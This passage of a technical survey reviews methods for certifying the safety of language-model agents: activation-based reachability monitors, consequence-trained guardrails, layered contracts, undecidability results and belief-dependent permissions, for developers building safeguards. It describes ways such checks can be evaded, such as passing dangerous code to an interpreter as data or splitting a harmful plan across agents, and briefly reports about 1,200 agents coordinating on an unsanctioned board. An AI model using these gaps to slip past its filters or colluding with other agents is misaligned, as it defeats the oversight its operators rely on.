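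These conditions can fail for ordinary reasons. For example, a filter built on the instructions from the 2026 security exercises would have certified an environment without internet access, but the real environment was connected to the internet. The certificate should therefore include a test of the real connections and permissions, run from outside the agent.

### Reachability inside the model

No short list of predicates can define offensive language, so Karnik and Bansal (2025), in *Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability*, apply reachability analysis to the model's activations. The state $z_t$ is the list of numbers that one layer computes for the latest word piece. They assume that each state leads to only one next state if the model always chooses the most probable next word piece. A classifier trained on about 58 million tweets rates the text,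 and a rating above 0.5 counts as failure.

With $\ell(z)$ for 0.5 minus the rating, the value of a state is the worst margin in the rest of the answer:

$$V(z_t) = \min_{\tau \ge t}\ \ell(z_\tau).$$

There is no maximum over actions because the model continues on its own. A small neural network learns to estimate $V$ from recorded answers. When the estimate falls below a threshold, the software tries small random changes to the activations and keeps the one with the highest estimated value.

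Karnik and Bansal tested this on five open models, using prompts that had produced offensive answers. The better of their two versions made between 54 and 85 percent of the answers inoffensive, depending on the model. Some of the new answers made little sense, such as a question about how the reader would feel in the shoes of "a 5000mm snowstorm".

When monitoring Llama2-7b, the same version caught 98 percent of the offensive answers and wrongly flagged 25 percent of the others. On one test set, 14 percent of Llama2-7b's answers were offensive, so at these rates about six in ten alarms would be false. That may be acceptable if an alarm only triggers a rewrite, but it would be a nuisance if every alarm stopped the agent.

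This is the closest anyone has come to a joint state for a language model, since the activations presumably reflect whatever the model has inferred so far. However, the activations for one token leave out much of what the model has stored about earlier text, so two contexts with the same state could continue differently. Deployed models also usually choose their words partly at random. Nobody has bounded the error of the learned value function, and the classifier that defined failure in training also judged the results. The method can warn that an answer may be unsafe, but it doesn't prove that an answer without a warning will be safe.

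### Guardrails trained on consequences

In *From Refusal to Recovery*, Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025) train a guardrail on the eventual consequences of an agent's actions, because a guardrail that judges only the next step often reacts too late to prevent a crash. The guardrail is a language model with a billion weights that reads a text description of the situation, such as the distances to nearby obstacles. It learns through reinforcement to predict how close to failure each action will eventually bring the system, and it supplies a replacement when an action looks too dangerous.

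In a driving simulation, the guardrail's own policy brought the car safely to its goal in 77.3 percent of runs and failed in 18.8 percent. A version that knew the exact positions succeeded in 85.2 percent. The best of five general-purpose models, GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, succeeded in 39.5 percent, though current models might do much better. In a shopping task, the guardrail kept the basket within budget from seven of eight starting points, compared with five of eight for the model it was trained from, but eight starting points are too few to conclude much.

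However, of the driving actions from which the guardrail's fallback could not recover, the guardrail classified only 56 percent as unsafe. This figure matters most to a certifier because it shows that the guardrail overestimated its own ability to rescue the car, and a safety proof can't hold with that kind of error.

A developer could test the finished guardrail statistically, as Hu did with 20,000 simulated crossings. The result would apply only to the tested combination of guardrail and agent, since another model would lead the guardrail into different situations. Training also requires a simulator that reports consequences reliably, and Pandya and colleagues acknowledge that many kinds of agent work don't have one.

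Baheri and Wei's comparison with a guardrail that can only refuse shows a limit of their approach. The refusing guardrail had the lowest failure rate, but only because the simulation ended whenever it stopped the car. The assumption of a safe stop fails for a real car at speed, which can't simply halt, but it usually holds for a shopping agent, which can leave the basket unchanged.

### Contracts between layers

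An agent that controls a robot needs several kinds of evidence, some of which becomes available only once the robot is moving. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) proposes three layers of checks. The first compares the agent's plan with its instructions and rules before the robot observes anything. The second checks whether engineers certified the robot for its present situation, and the third corrects the robot's movements as it acts. Each layer has a contract that states what the layer assumes and how likely it is to deliver its guarantee when its assumptions hold. One layer's guarantee supplies the next layer's assumption.

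The probability that all three layers do their job is

$$P(\text{safe}) = p_U \cdot p_{O|U} \cdot p_{F|OU},$$

where $p_U$ is the first layer's success rate, $p_{O|U}$ is the second layer's rate when the first has succeeded, and $p_{F|OU}$ is the third layer's rate when both have. If each is 0.99, the total is 0.970. If the developer knows only the three separate success rates, the total is still at least their sum minus 2, which is 0.97 here.

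Bensalem and colleagues also give a bound that adds the probability that both layers fail, for each of the three pairs of layers. This isn't a valid lower bound. Suppose the same language model runs all three layers, and a bad prompt makes them all fail in the same 1 percent of jobs. The system is then safe in 99 percent of jobs, but the formula gives $0.97 + 3 \times 0.01$, or 100 percent. Adding the probabilities for only two of the three pairs gives a valid bound, which is 99 percent in this case.

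The larger difficulty is estimating the probabilities. The developer has to do this from recorded jobs, and do it again if the model changes. Each whole job counts as one observation, as with the simulated crossings, because its steps depend on one another. The paper presents no experiments, only an illustrative calculation for a care robot.

Its claim that fewer than three layers can't work is weaker than it sounds, because it counts one component that checks at three different times as three layers. Still, the contracts are a good way to organise a certificate, because each layer can use its own method. A developer could put Baheri and Wei's filter in the layer that checks tool calls and keep that part of the evidence when the language model changes.

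### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Two papers from 2026 prove that no general method can certify every agent. Both rely on Rice's theorem (1953), which states that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the program's behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have it or none do.

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) extends this to systems that rewrite themselves. Suppose a fixed rule turns each version of a system into the next. Whether the rule preserves a version's status as safe or unsafe is a property of that version's behaviour. If the rule makes at least one safe version unsafe, and a program that never produces any output remains unsafe under it, Rice's theorem applies again, and no algorithm can decide for every version whether its status will be preserved.

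Gumbau Mezquita concludes that knowing the present version is safe doesn't help predict whether the next one will be, but this is true only for some update rules. It's false for the paper's example, where the rule makes every safe version unsafe, so if the present version is safe, the next one won't be. It's true if safety means answering question 0 correctly and the next version answers question 0 as the present one answers question 1. Knowing that the present version answers question 0 correctly then doesn't help, and no algorithm can predict every program's answer to question 1.

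Gumbau Mezquita also proves that a checker with a finite list of cases, fixed in advance, can approve an unsafe system at every stage of its development, because the system only has to behave well on those cases. A tester who draws cases at random after the developer has finished the system avoids this problem, but the result is a bound on the failure rate, not a proof about every case.

Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, study agents that can run programs. Suppose an agent runs a tool on its input and, if the tool finishes, runs a dangerous program. This agent is safe only if the tool never finishes. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no algorithm can predict, for every program, whether it will finish.

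If a program counts as dangerous whenever it behaves exactly like some known dangerous program, no filter can block all dangerous programs and only those. A finite blacklist fails because every program has infinitely many equivalent versions. A list of approved tools fails if it includes an interpreter, a tool that runs whatever code it receives, because the agent can pass it a dangerous program as data.

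Because real agents have limited memory and time, the question is decidable, but answering it is still impractical. Franco and Gershenson prove that it is PSPACE-complete, like exact planning over beliefs. A tester who can only run the agent may have to try every possible context, which is infeasible for a language model.

Baheri and Wei's bound still holds because their method only checks which of a few listed states the permitted calls could lead to. This is easier than predicting what the model will do or recognising every dangerous program, and their file-system example has only 96 combinations of state and call. Their filter also blocks some harmless actions. The theorems rule out a filter that makes no mistakes in either direction, but a filter that never permits harm is easy to build because it can halt the agent every time.

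A code interpreter takes away much of this advantage. If the agent may run arbitrary code, the list of outcomes for that call has to include everything the code could do with its permissions. The developer can shorten the list by running the code where it can't reach the network or production files. The certificate then depends on that isolation, which is the kind of assumption that failed in the 2026 security exercises.

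Restricting the changes works for self-modification too. Gumbau Mezquita notes that the theorem needn't apply if the system can choose only from a small set of permitted modifications, though the system then loses some of its ability to improve. SafeAdapt already restricts changes in small networks by keeping each weight within a certified interval.

Agents that are each safe alone can be dangerous together. In Franco and Gershenson's example, one agent sends a number, and another runs a dangerous program when it receives that number. They see a similar pattern in a 2026 hacking incident, in which around 1,200 agents shared messages and files on an unsanctioned board. Separate filters could each let through a harmless-looking half of a harmful plan. If agents share files or accounts, the developer should put one filter in front of the shared tools, with predicates that record what all the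 agents have done.

### Letting permissions depend on belief

Baheri and Wei's filter doesn't use the model's beliefs, which is safe but can be too restrictive. For example, a refund agent that must never pay a false claim can't pay any claim without a person's approval, because a dishonest customer can always tell the same story as an honest one.

Bensalem and colleagues suggest an *autonomy envelope*, which sets how independently the agent may act, which tools it may use and how many steps it may take before the next check. The envelope depends on the estimated state of the world and has to shrink when conditions get worse. For the refund agent, a separate program could compute the estimate from the courier's record, as described earlier. The filter can then treat "the probability that the claim is honest is at least 0.95" as one more predicate.

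Suppose 90 percent of claims are honest and, as before, the record shows a delivery for 20 percent of honest claims and 80 percent of false ones. If the record shows no delivery, the odds that the claim is honest rise from 9:1 to 36:1, a probability of 0.973, and the agent may pay. If it shows a delivery, the probability falls to 0.69 and a person decides. The agent then pays 74 percent of claims without help. The certificate should state both the share of these payments that go to false claims, 2.7 percent, and the share of false claims that the agent pays, 20 percent.

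The program must count each record only once. Otherwise, for a new customer who starts at even odds, an agent could look up the same record three times and raise the probability to 0.985 instead of 0.8, which would unlock the payment. The customer must also be unable to influence the record, for example by having the parcel redirected to a neighbour.

A fixed limit can contain the damage if the agent's belief is wrong. If the shop allows at most 100 automatic refunds a day of up to 50 dollars each, it can't lose more than 5,000 dollars a day to them, whatever the agent or its customers do. This holds because the limit doesn't depend on the belief, which only affects which claims the agent pays within it.

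Changing permissions mid-job is also easier for such an agent than for the car at the crossing, whose belief changed after it had passed its last stopping point. An agent that can stop safely between calls can lose a permission at any moment without getting trapped, and its belief matters only when it is about to do something irreversible. An agent halfway through moving a database may have no safe place to stop, and its developer would have to analyse its future beliefs as carefully as the car's.

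| Method | Main conditions | Does a language-model agent meet them? |
|---|---|---|
| Filter on tool calls, with a bound from logs | Predicates that capture the relevant history, complete lists of outcomes, a safe stop | Often, with a fixed set of simple tools; rarely with unrestricted code or internet access |
| Belief-conditioned reachability | A list of hypotheses, a known learning rule, a small joint state | Not for the model's own beliefs; possibly for a few hypotheses in a separate program |
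| Planning over beliefs with a risk limit | Reliable probabilities for each observation | Only for evidence that interested parties can't alter |
| Statistical test of the complete agent | Representative jobs, and the same model, notes and tools as in the test | Yes, until one of them changes |
| Runtime monitor with a fallback | An alarm before the harm, and a safe fallback | For steps that someone can still stop or undo |
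| Reachability in the model's activations | A complete state and an exact value function | No, but it can give early warnings |
| Guardrail trained on consequences | An accurate simulator and an exact value function | No, but a developer can test it statistically |
| Contracts between layers | A success rate for each layer, measured on separate jobs | Partly, with new estimates for every new model |
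| Permissions that depend on belief | A belief computed outside the model from protected evidence, a safe stop, a fixed limit on losses | Yes, for limited actions such as small refunds |
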